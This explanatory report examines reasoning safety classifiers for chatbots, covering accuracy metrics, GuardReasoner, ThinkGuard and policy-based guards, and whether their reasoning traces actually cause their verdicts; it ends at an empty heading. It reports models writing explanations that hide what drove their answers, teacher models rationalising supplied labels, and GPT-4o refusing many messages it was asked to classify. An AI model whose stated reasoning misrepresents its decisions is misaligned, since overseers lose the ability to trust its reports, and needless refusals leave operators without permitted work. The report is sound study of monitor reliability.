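# Reasoning Safety Classifiers and the Reliability of Their Reasoning Traces

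## What a reasoning guardrail is and what a reliable trace would be

A safety guardrail, or guard, is a classifier that labels each message going into or coming out of an AI system, such as a chatbot, as safe or unsafe. Whoever runs the system decides what to do with unsafe messages, such as blocking them or sending them to a human reviewer. Many guards are language models. A reasoning guardrail is a guard that writes out reasons before it gives its label. The written reasons are called the trace, and the label is called the verdict.

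When a guard writes "this message asks for a weapon, rule 3 forbids that, so it is unsafe", that reasoning may have led to the verdict, or the model may have produced sensible reasons for a verdict it would have given anyway. The text looks the same in both cases, so a reader who naturally takes it as the explanation may be wrong. We therefore need to know both how often these guards' verdicts are right and how much the verdicts depend on the stated reasons.

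### Where a guard sits and how it produces a verdict

Some guards classify only the user's prompt. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes one called ARBITER, which is built on an 8-billion-parameter model. It labels the prompt and, if the label is "unsafe", also returns the words in the prompt that support that label. Other guards, such as ResponseGuard, the image-and-text guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), classify the chatbot's reply. Many guards do both. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) defines this task as a function that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a label for each. The two labels can differ. For example, a chatbot that refuses a request for bomb instructions has given a safe response to an unsafe prompt.

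A label-only guard outputs a verdict and no trace. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes the common versions. An encoder reads the whole message in a single pass and condenses it into a list of numbers. A final layer turns that list into a score for each label, and the label with the highest score becomes the verdict. A label-only guard can also be a generative model, the kind that powers chatbots, trained to output the verdict as a word and then stop.

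A reasoning guard generates its trace one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and generates the verdict last, with the trace now part of its input. GuardReasoner, a 2025 system, trains a model to work this way. Write x for the message, r for the trace and y for the verdict, and the procedure is:

P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

Most of the argument about these guards concerns the last factor, which conditions the verdict on both the message x and the trace r. The verdict can depend on r, but it doesn't have to, because a model can learn to predict the verdict from x alone.

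Generating the trace also takes time, since every token needs its own pass through the network. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that ResponseGuard, which classifies in one pass, is better at detecting harmful responses than one reasoning guard and runs about 150 times faster.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Four numbers describe how well a guard labels messages, and all of them come from one table of counts. Suppose a guard screens 1,000 messages, of which 100 are really unsafe:

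| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe messages | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe messages | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the guard catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe messages that it wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. More than a third of this guard's flags are therefore false despite the low FPR, because safe messages are far more common than unsafe ones.

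F1, the usual headline score for guards, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 ≈ 0.71

Papers usually multiply F1 by 100 and report it as 71. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a guard can't score well by flagging every message. If it flagged all 1,000, it would have perfect recall but 10% precision, and its F1 would be only 0.18.

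F1 also depends on the mix of messages in the test. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the same guard tested on 500 unsafe and 500 safe messages catches 400 of the unsafe messages and wrongly flags 25 of the safe ones. Its F1 rises to 0.86, although the guard itself has not improved. F1 scores can therefore be meaningfully compared only on the same test set.

Many guards base their verdict on a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a message counts as unsafe. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses, so some studies report recall at a 1% false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of unsafe messages the guard catches when it may flag at most 1% of safe ones.

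None of these numbers takes any account of the trace. A guard could attach gibberish to every verdict and keep its F1.

### Why builders want a trace

One hope is that reasoning makes a guardrail more accurate. Islam and colleagues argue that predicting a label directly can fall short on ambiguous prompts, where a guard has to weigh intent and context. Their ARBITER writes the strongest innocent and strongest harmful readings of the prompt and compares them before giving a label.

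In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) test a guard that can run with reasoning on or off. On policies (the written rules that a guard applies) that were not in its training, its F1 was 86.6 without reasoning and 88.2 with it. The gain was mainly on these unfamiliar policies, as the guard's average across five standard safety benchmarks rose only from 89.8 to 90.0. Reasoning did not help DynaGuard, an older 8-billion-parameter guard, on the same unfamiliar policies, where it scored 79.6 without reasoning and 79.4 with it. For AdaGuard, reasoning more than quadrupled the average time per example, from 2.64 seconds to 11.55.

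The second reason for wanting a trace is that reasoning may help a classifier apply new rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that older classifiers never see the policy. Their developers label thousands of examples under a set of rules, and the classifier has to infer the rules from the labels. If the rules change, someone has to retrain it. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy as input alongside the content, which can be a user's message, a chatbot's reply or a full chat. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and apply it the same day. OpenAI credits reasoning with helping the models handle newly written policies. But a classifier can accept a new policy without reasoning. AdaGuard with reasoning off also takes a new policy with every request, and its F1 was only 1.6 points lower than with reasoning on.

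Operators can also use the reasoning for auditing. OpenAI tells developers that they can review it to understand how the model reaches its decisions. Na doubts that reasoning makes guards more accurate, but grants that a readable rationale is useful to an operator even when it doesn't change the verdict. That seems right if the operator only needs to explain to a user why the guard blocked their message, since any correct argument under the rules will do. But to predict how the guard will treat future messages, the operator needs the argument that actually led to the verdict.

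### Three things "reliable" can mean

A trace can be reliable in at least three ways, and a guard can manage one without the others.

*Entailment* holds when the verdict follows from the trace. A reader can check this using only the trace and the verdict.

A trace has *grounding* when it describes the message accurately and applies the correct policy rule. A reader can check this by comparing the trace with the message and the policy, without the verdict.

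*Causal dependence* holds when changing the content of the trace would change the verdict. Reading the trace can't establish this, so testing it requires altering the trace and running the guard again. A trace is post-hoc if it merely justifies a verdict the model had already reached.

*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) defines entailment and grounding for guards in roughly these terms and scores each separately. It distinguishes both from the older debate over whether a language model's reasoning is "faithful", because a guard's reasons must support its answer and also correctly apply rules set out in an outside document. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) studies general reasoning models, and its definition of faithfulness does not include grounding. It requires "stance consistency", which is close to entailment, and "causal influence", and deliberately leaves aside whether the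 answer is correct.

An invented case shows how the three come apart. A hardware shop runs a chatbot behind a guard, and its policy has two rules. Rule 1: flag any request for help opening a lock on a space that someone else owns or rents, unless the message states that this person agreed. Rule 2: do not flag requests about the writer's own space. A customer writes:

> My flatmate is away till Sunday and her bedroom's locked. How do I get in without the key? My laptop charger is in there.

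Plenty of people would sympathise, but under rule 1 the correct verdict is unsafe.

Suppose the guard's trace reads, "The room is the flatmate's and the message does not mention her agreement, so rule 1 applies," and the verdict is safe. The trace is grounded because it has the facts and the rule right, but entailment fails because the verdict contradicts the reasons. Causal dependence could still hold. For example, the word "agreement" might make the model more likely to answer "safe", so that deleting that clause would change the verdict to unsafe.

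Now suppose the trace reads, "The writer lives in this flat, so the door is the writer's own and rule 2 applies," and the verdict is again safe. The verdict follows from the reasons. If a tester corrects the mistake about whose room it is and the verdict switches to unsafe, the trace also passes the causal test. But it fails on grounding, because the room isn't the writer's.

A trace can be unreliable even when nothing in it looks wrong. The guard writes that the room is the flatmate's, that she has not agreed and that rule 1 applies, and it gives the verdict "unsafe". A reviewer would approve this trace. But the guard may have learned in training to flag any message containing "without the key". In that case, the verdict would stay "unsafe" even if a tester deleted the trace or replaced it with one arguing for rule 2. The reasons in the trace were good, but they didn't affect the verdict.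 The guard would also flag a customer who has locked herself out of her own bedroom and asks how to get in without the key, although anyone who trusted the earlier trace would have predicted the opposite.

A reviewer with the logs and the policy can catch the contradictory trace and the mistaken one. The idle one takes an experiment.

### Testing whether the verdict depends on the trace

The standard experiments come from two 2023 papers on general language models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) altered the input by giving models worked examples that pointed towards a particular answer. The models followed this bias, but their written reasoning gave some other explanation and didn't mention it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the question the same and altered the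 reasoning in four ways, using a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

- **Cutting the trace short.** They stopped the trace after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer at once. If the answer after one sentence already matches the final answer, the remaining sentences probably changed nothing.
- **Inserting an error.** A second model rewrote one sentence so that it contained a mistake. The original model then continued from the mistake and answered. An unchanged answer suggests that the model was ignoring its own reasoning.
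- **Paraphrasing.** Another model reworded the opening of the trace without seeing the question, and the original model finished it. This checks whether the useful information sits in some quirk of the wording that a human reader would miss.
- **Filler.** They replaced the trace with rows of dots. This checks whether the model benefits merely from having more computation before it answers.

For the flatmate message, a tester could cut the trace off after "The room is the flatmate's", or edit "does not mention her agreement" to "mentions her agreement", and see whether the verdict changes.

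Lanham and colleagues found that how much a model's answer depended on its reasoning varied widely by task. Reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely changed accuracy, and filler text didn't raise it, so neither hidden wording nor extra computation seemed to explain why reasoning helps. Larger models depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. One plausible explanation is that a trace makes less difference when the model can already answer the question without it. If that carries over to guards, traces will affect verdicts least on the messages that are easy for a guard to classify.

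Answers can also depend on the trace when reasoning barely improves accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning added about one point of accuracy, yet that task ranked second for how strongly the answer depended on the trace. So if a guard's F1 stays flat when it starts reasoning, its trace may still change verdicts, with about as many going from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

Work from 2026 has refined these tests in several directions, still mostly on general models. Han and colleagues insert a flawed argument for a different answer from the model's own at the start of its reasoning, then let the model continue. To pass, the model must show some effect of the inserted argument, and its output must be coherent both with and without it. Across twelve open models and 7,186 problems, 49.7% of the outputs they evaluated failed. Most failures were breaks in coherence, such as following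 the inserted argument and then giving another answer without pointing out the flaw, so the figure does not mean that half of all traces have no effect on the answer. They also compared versions of the same model and found that adding reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards good outputs, after ordinary fine-tuning lowered the pass rate. In one family it fell from 60% to 46%. AdaGuard is also trained with reinforcement learning, but its reward includes a grade for the quality of the reasoning, which the rewards that Han and colleagues criticise mostly lack.

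Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure the model's confidence because counting changed answers misses smaller effects. They corrupt one step, drop everything after it, and record how far the model's margin in favour of the right answer shrinks. On a set of logic puzzles, Gemma-2-9B's margin grew by about half when they corrupted the reasoning. The model got 99% of those puzzles right without relying on the steps it wrote.

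Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, ran versions of all four tests in eight languages and found evidence that models rely on their reasoning when they can't recall the answer. On knowledge questions, a one-word mistake in the trace shifted the model's confidence for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language with far less text to learn from. The Yoruba figure needs some caution, because only 35% of the outputs in that language were valid, compared with 97% in English. Paraphrasing the trace changed the answer twice as often as inserting a deliberate mistake did, so the researchers stopped treating a paraphrase as a harmless edit. If a verdict changes after a paraphrase, a tester has to check that the paraphrase kept the original meaning.

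Guards have had much less of this testing. Islam and colleagues observe that existing reasoning guards generally come without any analysis of whether their explanations are faithful. AdaGuard's training includes something close to such an analysis. Whenever the model turns reasoning on for a policy, the training procedure also samples a verdict on the same message and policy with reasoning off, and compares the two. Reasoning that fixed a wrong verdict receives the top reward, 1.5. Reasoning that broke a correct verdict receives a penalty of 1.25, and reasoning that made no difference to a correct verdict receives 0.8 or 1.0, depending on how hard the case was. This comparison measures whether having a trace changes the verdict, but not whether the content of the trace does.

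### Flips that come from a broken format

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) shows how large this difference is. Its model follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The model isn't a guard, but its task resembles a guard's in the ways that matter here. It has two possible outputs, one of which is the right choice only about 13% of the time, and the two kinds of mistake have different consequences.

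Cutting the model's reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of the decisions it made with its full reasoning. This is usually read as decent evidence that the content matters. Replacing the full reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3% of the decisions.

Much of that comes from the model's tendency to speak up when it has no reasoning. With reasoning switched off, it interrupted at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, against 23.2% with reasoning on. Damaging the trace pushes it back towards that default, and nearly all the changed decisions went from silence to speaking. A good part of the 27.7% therefore reflects the disruption itself, and would have appeared whatever the missing sentences contained. Similarly, if a guard flagged everything whenever its trace was missing, every safe message would flip to unsafe under the filler test, and the guard would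 misleadingly seem to depend heavily on the reasons in its trace.

The remedy is to compare the two alterations with each other. The model kept its original decision 12.6 percentage points more often with half of its real reasoning than with filler. Mendi and Bent attribute this difference to the content of the reasoning. The difference is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 7 × 10⁻⁸).

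They also warn against using the probability of the chosen output as a shortcut for two-way decisions. In their model, that probability stayed near one whether the reasoning was present, absent or corrupted, so it could not distinguish these cases. The margin that Ye and colleagues use should be less prone to this problem because it comes from the raw scores, before the model converts them into probabilities.

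Mendi and Bent also tried to train the model to depend on its trace, by giving a bonus for correct decisions that changed when they truncated it. Three training runs with the bonus produced gaps of 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points, all smaller than the starting gap of 12.6. They attribute this to the lack of a filler control, without which a model can earn the bonus by needing some text where the reasoning goes, whatever its content.

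## GuardReasoner: training a classifier to reason before it labels

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) taught a guard model to reason before giving a verdict. They wanted to fix three weaknesses they saw in label-only guards: limited accuracy, verdicts with no explanation, and trouble with kinds of harm outside their fixed training categories. Many later experiments on reasoning guards reuse GuardReasoner's data or models.

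GuardReasoner reads a user's prompt together with a chatbot's reply and labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused or complied. Refusal needs its own label because a harmless reply can be either a refusal, such as turning down a bomb request, or an answer, such as sharing a soup recipe. The guard is built on Meta's open Llama models, in versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

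### Training on written traces

Liu and colleagues started with four public datasets that had labels but no reasoning. About two-thirds of the examples came from WildGuardTrain, and the rest came from BeaverTails, Aegis and ToxicChat. They used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to write the missing reasoning traces. The resulting dataset has 127,544 examples and 460,659 reasoning steps, an average of about 3.6 steps per example.

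Liu and colleagues state that they gave GPT-4o the prompt, the response and the "ground truth labels", and asked it for the reasoning steps in between. They also told it to think step by step, make each step as small as possible, keep the reasoning consistent with the conclusion and follow a set format. Every trace in the dataset is therefore label-conditioned, meaning that GPT-4o wrote it to reach a verdict it had already been given.

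In the first training stage, the base model sees the prompt and response (x) and learns to reproduce the trace (r) and then the labels (y). The loss on one example is:

−log P(r, y | x) = −log P(r | x) − log P(y | x, r)

The first term on the right is large when the model assigns a low probability to GPT-4o's trace. The second is large when the model assigns a low probability to the correct labels given that trace. Most of the training goes into the first term because traces are long. The finished 8B guard generates about 260 tokens per message, while a version that outputs only labels generates about 17.

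### Training on hard samples

The second stage concentrates on hard samples, which are messages that the model labels correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. To find them, Liu and colleagues ran the model several times on each training example, with enough randomness that its outputs varied. They also trained three extra models on different mixtures of the data and added the hard samples that those models found. This produced about 23,000 training pairs for the 1B guard, 14,000 for the 3B and 15,000 for the 8B.

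Each pair consists of one correct attempt and one incorrect attempt at the same message, including their traces. The guard learns from the pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes a model more likely to produce the better of two outputs. The loss on one pair is:

−α log σ(A − B)

A = β log [P(r⁺, y⁺ | x) / P_ref(r⁺, y⁺ | x)]

B = β log [P(r⁻, y⁻ | x) / P_ref(r⁻, y⁻ | x)]

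r⁺ and y⁺ are the trace and labels of the correct attempt, and r⁻ and y⁻ are the trace and labels of the incorrect one. P_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model. A measures how much more likely the correct attempt has become during this stage, and B measures the same for the incorrect attempt. The function σ maps the difference A − B to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the guard may drift from the reference model. The loss falls as A increases relative to B. The weight α ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher for messages that the model got wrong more often.

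Only the labels determine which attempt counts as correct, so the loss rewards a muddled trace that ends in the right verdict just as it would a careful one. The loss also scores the trace and the labels as a single string, and it does not favour better reasoning over better guessing. The guard can therefore improve by becoming more likely either to write traces like the one in the correct attempt or to output the right label whatever the trace contains.

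The hard samples don't by themselves show that the trace affects the verdict. The same message received different verdicts after different traces, but sampling was random for both the trace and the verdict, so some verdicts could have changed even with the trace held fixed.

### What label-conditioned traces can teach

GPT-4o was given the answer before it wrote its traces, but GuardReasoner has to write its own without the answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this mismatch in general language models in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They argue that a student model trained on such traces learns a linear, confident style with no exploration, which fails when the answer is unknown.

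For the message from the customer who wants to get into her flatmate's locked bedroom, a teacher model given the label "unsafe" might begin its trace with "The bedroom belongs to someone else." One given the label "safe" might begin with "The user wants to fetch her own charger." Both sentences are true, but the choice between them already reveals the label. A student model trained to imitate these traces has to make the same choice in its first sentence, before it has done any reasoning about the message.

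Such traces can still teach the guard which facts and rules go with which verdict. They also teach it to match its verdict to its trace, because the two nearly always agree in training. That favours entailment, and it could even produce causal dependence, since a model that simply takes its verdict from the trace would do well in training. But the traces can't show the guard how to start undecided and work towards a verdict. Na argues that both of GuardReasoner's training stages push the trace to agree with a verdict the model has already formed.

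A supplied label can also distort the teacher's reasoning. *ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a teacher model had to explain why a chat about riding the subway without paying was unsafe, under a category that covers violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement. The model reasoned that fare evasion is a form of theft, then linked it to violence with "Maybe because fare evasion can sometimes lead to confrontations", a connection that a student trained on this text learns to make.

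*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) measured how strong this pull can be by giving a teacher model a randomly chosen wrong answer in place of the right one. The teacher's reasoning ended at that answer in 59.1% of cases, about 46 percentage points above chance. The paper's analysis predicts that the problem is worst when the supplied answer is short and comes with no working. The teacher was not writing traces for a guard, but safety labels are also very short answers.

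Telling the teacher to ignore the answer doesn't solve the problem. Peng and colleagues measured how much more certain a model becomes about each next word when it can see the answer. When they instructed the model not to reveal the answer, fewer of the answer's words appeared in the trace, but seeing the answer increased the model's certainty even more. They attribute this to the model having to keep track of the answer to avoid it. They had more success with a teacher that first wrote an abstract outline of the steps and then filled it in. Students of a teacher trained to do this scored up to 10 points higher than students of teachers told to hide the answer.

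A guard can also learn to reason without any supplied traces. In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) told a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about a list of safety rules before answering, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following the format and giving the correct label. In their tests, RSafe trained on about 10,000 examples and had a higher F1 than GuardReasoner 8B on four of six benchmarks. The guard never sees the label while it reasons, so it has no supplied justification to copy. But the reward ignores what the trace says, so a trace that has no effect on the label can still earn the full reward. Liu and colleagues later adopted part of this method in *GuardReasoner-VL*, a guard for images and text that learns first from written traces and then through reinforcement learning.

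### Results on thirteen benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested the guards on six benchmarks for prompt harm, five for response harm and two for refusal. For each task they averaged F1 across the benchmarks, giving larger benchmarks more weight, and then took the unweighted mean of the three task scores.

| Model | Prompt harm | Response harm | Refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.09 | 81.22 | 89.96 | 84.09 |
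| GuardReasoner 3B | 80.76 | 80.80 | 85.95 | 82.50 |
| WildGuard 7B | 77.99 | 77.95 | 89.94 | 81.96 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 77.68 | 79.06 | 88.51 | 81.75 |
| GPT-4o with chain of thought | 78.00 | 74.45 | 83.41 | 78.62 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 68.47 | 64.97 | 56.32 | 63.25 |

According to the abstract, the 8B guard scores 5.74 points higher than GPT-4o with chain of thought (an instruction to reason step by step) and 20.84 points higher than LLaMA Guard 3 8B, Meta's label-only guard. The 20.84 figure matches the table, but the table's scores for the GPT-4o comparison, 84.09 and 78.62, differ by 5.47 points, so two digits may have been swapped. An earlier workshop version of *GuardReasoner* gave this difference as 5.65.

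We can't learn much about reasoning from either comparison. GPT-4o reasons in this test too, so beating it mainly shows that a small model with specialist training can outdo a large one without it. GPT-4o also refused to process many of the messages (36.81% when it ran without chain of thought). Liu and colleagues counted these refusals as "harmful" or "refused" labels, so every safe message that GPT-4o declined to judge became a false alarm.

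GuardReasoner 8B and LLaMA Guard 3 8B share a base model, but the comparison between them is not tightly controlled, because they had different training data and only GuardReasoner went through the hard-sample stage. More than half of GuardReasoner's 20.84-point lead comes from refusal detection, although LLaMA Guard 3 classifies harmful content, not refusals. LLaMA Guard 3 scored higher than GuardReasoner 8B on two of the six prompt benchmarks, HarmBench and OpenAI Moderation.

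WildGuard is a more informative comparison because it outputs only labels and its training set supplied two-thirds of GuardReasoner's examples. GuardReasoner 8B beats it by only 2.13 points, and some of that gap may come from the base models rather than reasoning, since WildGuard's is different and slightly smaller.

### Which gains come from reasoning

To isolate reasoning, one would train the same base model on the same examples with and without traces. Liu and colleagues ran something close to this in their ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system at a time. These are the average F1 scores:

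| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuardTrain | 74.3 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Labels only, all four datasets | 72.3 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| Traces and labels | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| Traces and labels, then hard samples | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

(For the 1B model trained on labels from all four datasets, Liu and colleagues print an average of 74.7, but its three task scores average 72.3.)

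The comparison that matters is between the second and third rows, which share a base model and draw on the same four datasets. Adding traces appears to raise the average by between 9 and 16 points, which would be a huge effect, but the label-only baseline's results are strange. At 8B, adding three more datasets to WildGuardTrain lowered the average by 11 points, and F1 on refusal detection fell from 87.65 to 56.57. The largest of the three models also had the lowest score. Liu and colleagues describe the two label-only versions as comparable, which is hard to reconcile with the 8B results.

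Training on the mixed labels probably went wrong, and if so, much of the apparent benefit of traces is just recovery from that failure. Na later retrained the 1B base model on GuardReasoner's examples with and without their traces and found almost no difference in F1, which supports this explanation. The model trained with traces scores 4.4 points higher than the 8B model trained on WildGuardTrain alone, but it was also trained on different data.

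The hard-sample stage adds between 0.7 and 1.0 points. This gain doesn't show the effect of reasoning alone either, because the stage changes the training objective and no label-only model went through an equivalent stage. A label-only guard might well gain as much from extra training on difficult messages.

More data also helped. On prompt harm, the 8B model's F1 rose from 77.83 to 80.35 as the number of training examples with traces grew from about 100,000 to 127,544. This gain was larger than the one from the hard-sample stage.

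### The case that the traces explain the verdicts

Liu and colleagues present explainability as one of GuardReasoner's three main advantages. The reasoning trace lets a person see how the guard interpreted the message and where it might have gone wrong. The trace can also describe a harm without being limited to a fixed list of categories.

Liu and colleagues conclude from a relabelling study that GuardReasoner's explanations help people find mislabelled data. They took cases in which GuardReasoner disagreed with a benchmark's label and showed three human annotators its prediction and explanation. The annotators then relabelled the cases. Their agreement rate was 93.8%, and a majority vote settled the disagreements. GuardReasoner 8B's average F1 rose from 84.09 against the original labels to 90.98 against the corrected ones.

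Some of those corrections are surely right, since LLaMA Guard 3, which had no part in the relabelling, also scored slightly better on all three tasks against the new labels. But the annotators reviewed only cases that counted as GuardReasoner's mistakes, so any label they changed could only raise its score. On prompt harm, GuardReasoner gained 8.8 points, compared with 3.3 for GPT-4o with chain of thought and 0.9 for LLaMA Guard 3. The annotators also read arguments for only one label. Without a second group that saw the messages alone, or saw arguments for the opposite label, it's impossible to tell how much the explanations helped annotators find the correct label and how much they merely persuaded them.

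Even a perfect result would show only that the traces are convincing justifications for the verdicts, not that the reasoning in them produced the verdicts. GPT-4o wrote the training traces to support labels it already had, so a guard that imitates them well should be convincing whether or not its reasoning affects its verdicts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their limitations section, where they call human agreement "a crude proxy for explainability" and note that checking the traces against the final predictions might reveal discrepancies. They leave that check to future work.

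The annotators in the relabelling study found errors in the test sets of all four collections that supplied the training examples. If the training labels contain similar errors, GPT-4o wrote reasons for some wrong labels, and GuardReasoner was trained on those reasons.

### ThinkGuard puts the label first

ThinkGuard, the system behind the subway example, uses the same kind of teaching but reverses the order of the output. Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model the true labels of BeaverTails examples and asked them for critiques, short explanations of why a chat is safe or unsafe. They then trained LLaMA Guard 3 8B to output the label first, then any categories of harm, then the critique. An operator who doesn't need the critique can save time by stopping the model after the label.

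ThinkGuard's average F1 across four benchmarks was 74.8, against 72.3 for the same model trained on labels alone. The gain came from ToxicChat (63.5 against 56.0) and WildGuardMix (78.7 against 73.8). The label-only version scored slightly higher on BeaverTails and OpenAI Moderation.

The critique could not have influenced the verdict in any of these tests, because the model wrote the verdict first. *SCOTT* (2023), a method for training small models to reason, puts the reasons before the answer so that they can affect it. But when Wen and colleagues trained a version of ThinkGuard to explain before labeling, it was less accurate. With 15,000 training examples, its accuracy on BeaverTails was 78.1%, against 81.2% for the version that labels first. With 9,000 examples, it again had lower accuracy but a higher F1.

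So training on traces can improve a classifier even if the traces play no part in its later decisions. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) reports the same effect in general language models and measured it across the network's layers. Models trained with reasons after the label gave that label a probability above 0.6 from layer 32 onwards in 80% of their correct outputs. Models trained without reasons did not reach that level until layer 44. Learning to write the reasons seems to have helped the models identify the answer at an earlier layer.

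This makes GuardReasoner's ablations harder to interpret. Even if the label-only baseline had been sound and traces had still added several points, the guard might have kept those points without writing traces after training. Testing this would require making the guard trained on traces answer without writing one.

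## Guards that reason from a written policy: NVIDIA's study and gpt-oss-safeguard

GuardReasoner and ThinkGuard learned what counts as unsafe from labelled examples. Other guards work from a written policy that the operator sends with each message. NVIDIA and OpenAI publish guards of this kind, and NVIDIA's researchers have compared such guards with and without reasoning traces.

### The policy as an input

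OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends writing a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and a few labelled examples close to the line. An invented policy for a pet owners' forum might look like this:

```
INSTRUCTIONS  Decide whether the post breaks this policy.
              Return the violation (0 or 1) and the rule.
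DEFINITIONS   Dose: how much of a medicine to give, or how often.
VIOLATES (1)  M1  The post asks what dose to give an animal.
              M2  The post recommends a dose for an animal.
SAFE (0)      The post only reports a dose that a vet prescribed.
EXAMPLES      "How much aspirin can a cat have?" -> 1
              "Our vet put Rex on half a tablet a day." -> 0
```

Someone posts, "The vet said one tablet a day for Biscuit but he's still limping. Would two hurt him?" A good trace would be: "The post reports the vet's dose, which is allowed, but then asks about a higher one. That is a request for a dose, so M1 applies." The guard would then output its verdict in the format the policy asked for:

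```
{"violation": 1, "policy_category": "M1"}
```

NVIDIA's guard would output "Prompt harm: harmful", where "harmful" means only that the message breaks the policy. In an example from NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, a customer asks a technical-support chatbot which stocks to buy. The correct label is "harmful" because the chatbot's policy rules out investment advice.

With p for the policy, the formula for a reasoning guard becomes:

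P(r, y | x, p) = P(r | x, p) × P(y | x, p, r)

The policy can affect the verdict through the trace r, or directly, since p also appears in the last factor. It can also have no effect. For example, a guard that learned in training that questions about pets are harmless might pass the post about Biscuit regardless of M1. Rule removal and the SafePyramid benchmark test for this kind of failure, while the NVIDIA and OpenAI results below mostly measure whether verdicts are correct.

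OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-safeguard gives reasonable output with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens works best. It advises operators to compress longer policies, avoid words like "generally", and state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. If a company compresses a long rulebook, the guard can apply the shortened version correctly and still make a decision that contradicts the original.

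### What traces added on standard tests

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the WildGuardMix dataset, one with labels only and the other with traces followed by labels. GuardReasoner's ablations only approximated this comparison.

Sreedhar and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, to write the traces. They gave it the list of harms, the conversation and the correct labels, and had it explain why the labels were right. The traces are therefore label-conditioned, like GuardReasoner's. The researchers read 100 of them and found repetition, rambling and explicit references to the correct labels. They filtered out such traces with pattern matching and a second model, then generated replacements. This removes visible mentions of the answer, but Peng and colleagues found that the answer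 can still shape the reasoning when the trace doesn't mention it.

These are average F1 scores, multiplied by 100. The first column averages nine scores from seven public datasets. DynaGuardrail (a test set, not the DynaGuard model) and CoSA test models on policies that were not in the training data.

| Guard | Standard safety | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B without guard training | 77.4 | 74.6 | 82.2 |
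| Labels only | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| Full traces | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Full traces, 5,000 examples | 84.2 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| Full traces, 500 examples | 82.8 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| One-sentence traces | 84.1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| Dual mode, reasoning off | 84.7 | 87.7 | 83.2 |
| Dual mode, reasoning on | 84.6 | 87.0 | 86.5 |

On standard safety, reasoning raised the average score by 0.9 points, and the whole gain came from two of the nine scores. F1 rose from 72.4 to 79.3 on OpenAI Moderation and from 87.9 to 93.8 on the responses in XSTest, a dataset built around harmless prompts that contain alarming words. On the other seven scores, the label-only guard averaged slightly higher, at 84.1 against 83.4.

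Even that gain doesn't seem to require writing a trace. Sreedhar and colleagues trained a dual-mode guard on examples of which a random half included traces, using a marker at the start of each prompt to select the mode. With reasoning off, this guard beat the label-only guard by 1.5 points on standard safety and matched its own score with reasoning on. It also kept the improvement on the two datasets that had produced the gain, scoring 79.6 on OpenAI Moderation and 92.5 on XSTest.

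GuardReasoner's ablations lacked this check. As with ThinkGuard, training on the traces helped, and the guard didn't need them afterwards. But the dual-mode guard had been trained to answer without a trace, so its scores don't show how a guard that always reasons would perform if its trace were deleted. They also don't show whether the dual-mode guard's verdicts depend on its trace when reasoning is on.

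### Shorter traces and fewer examples

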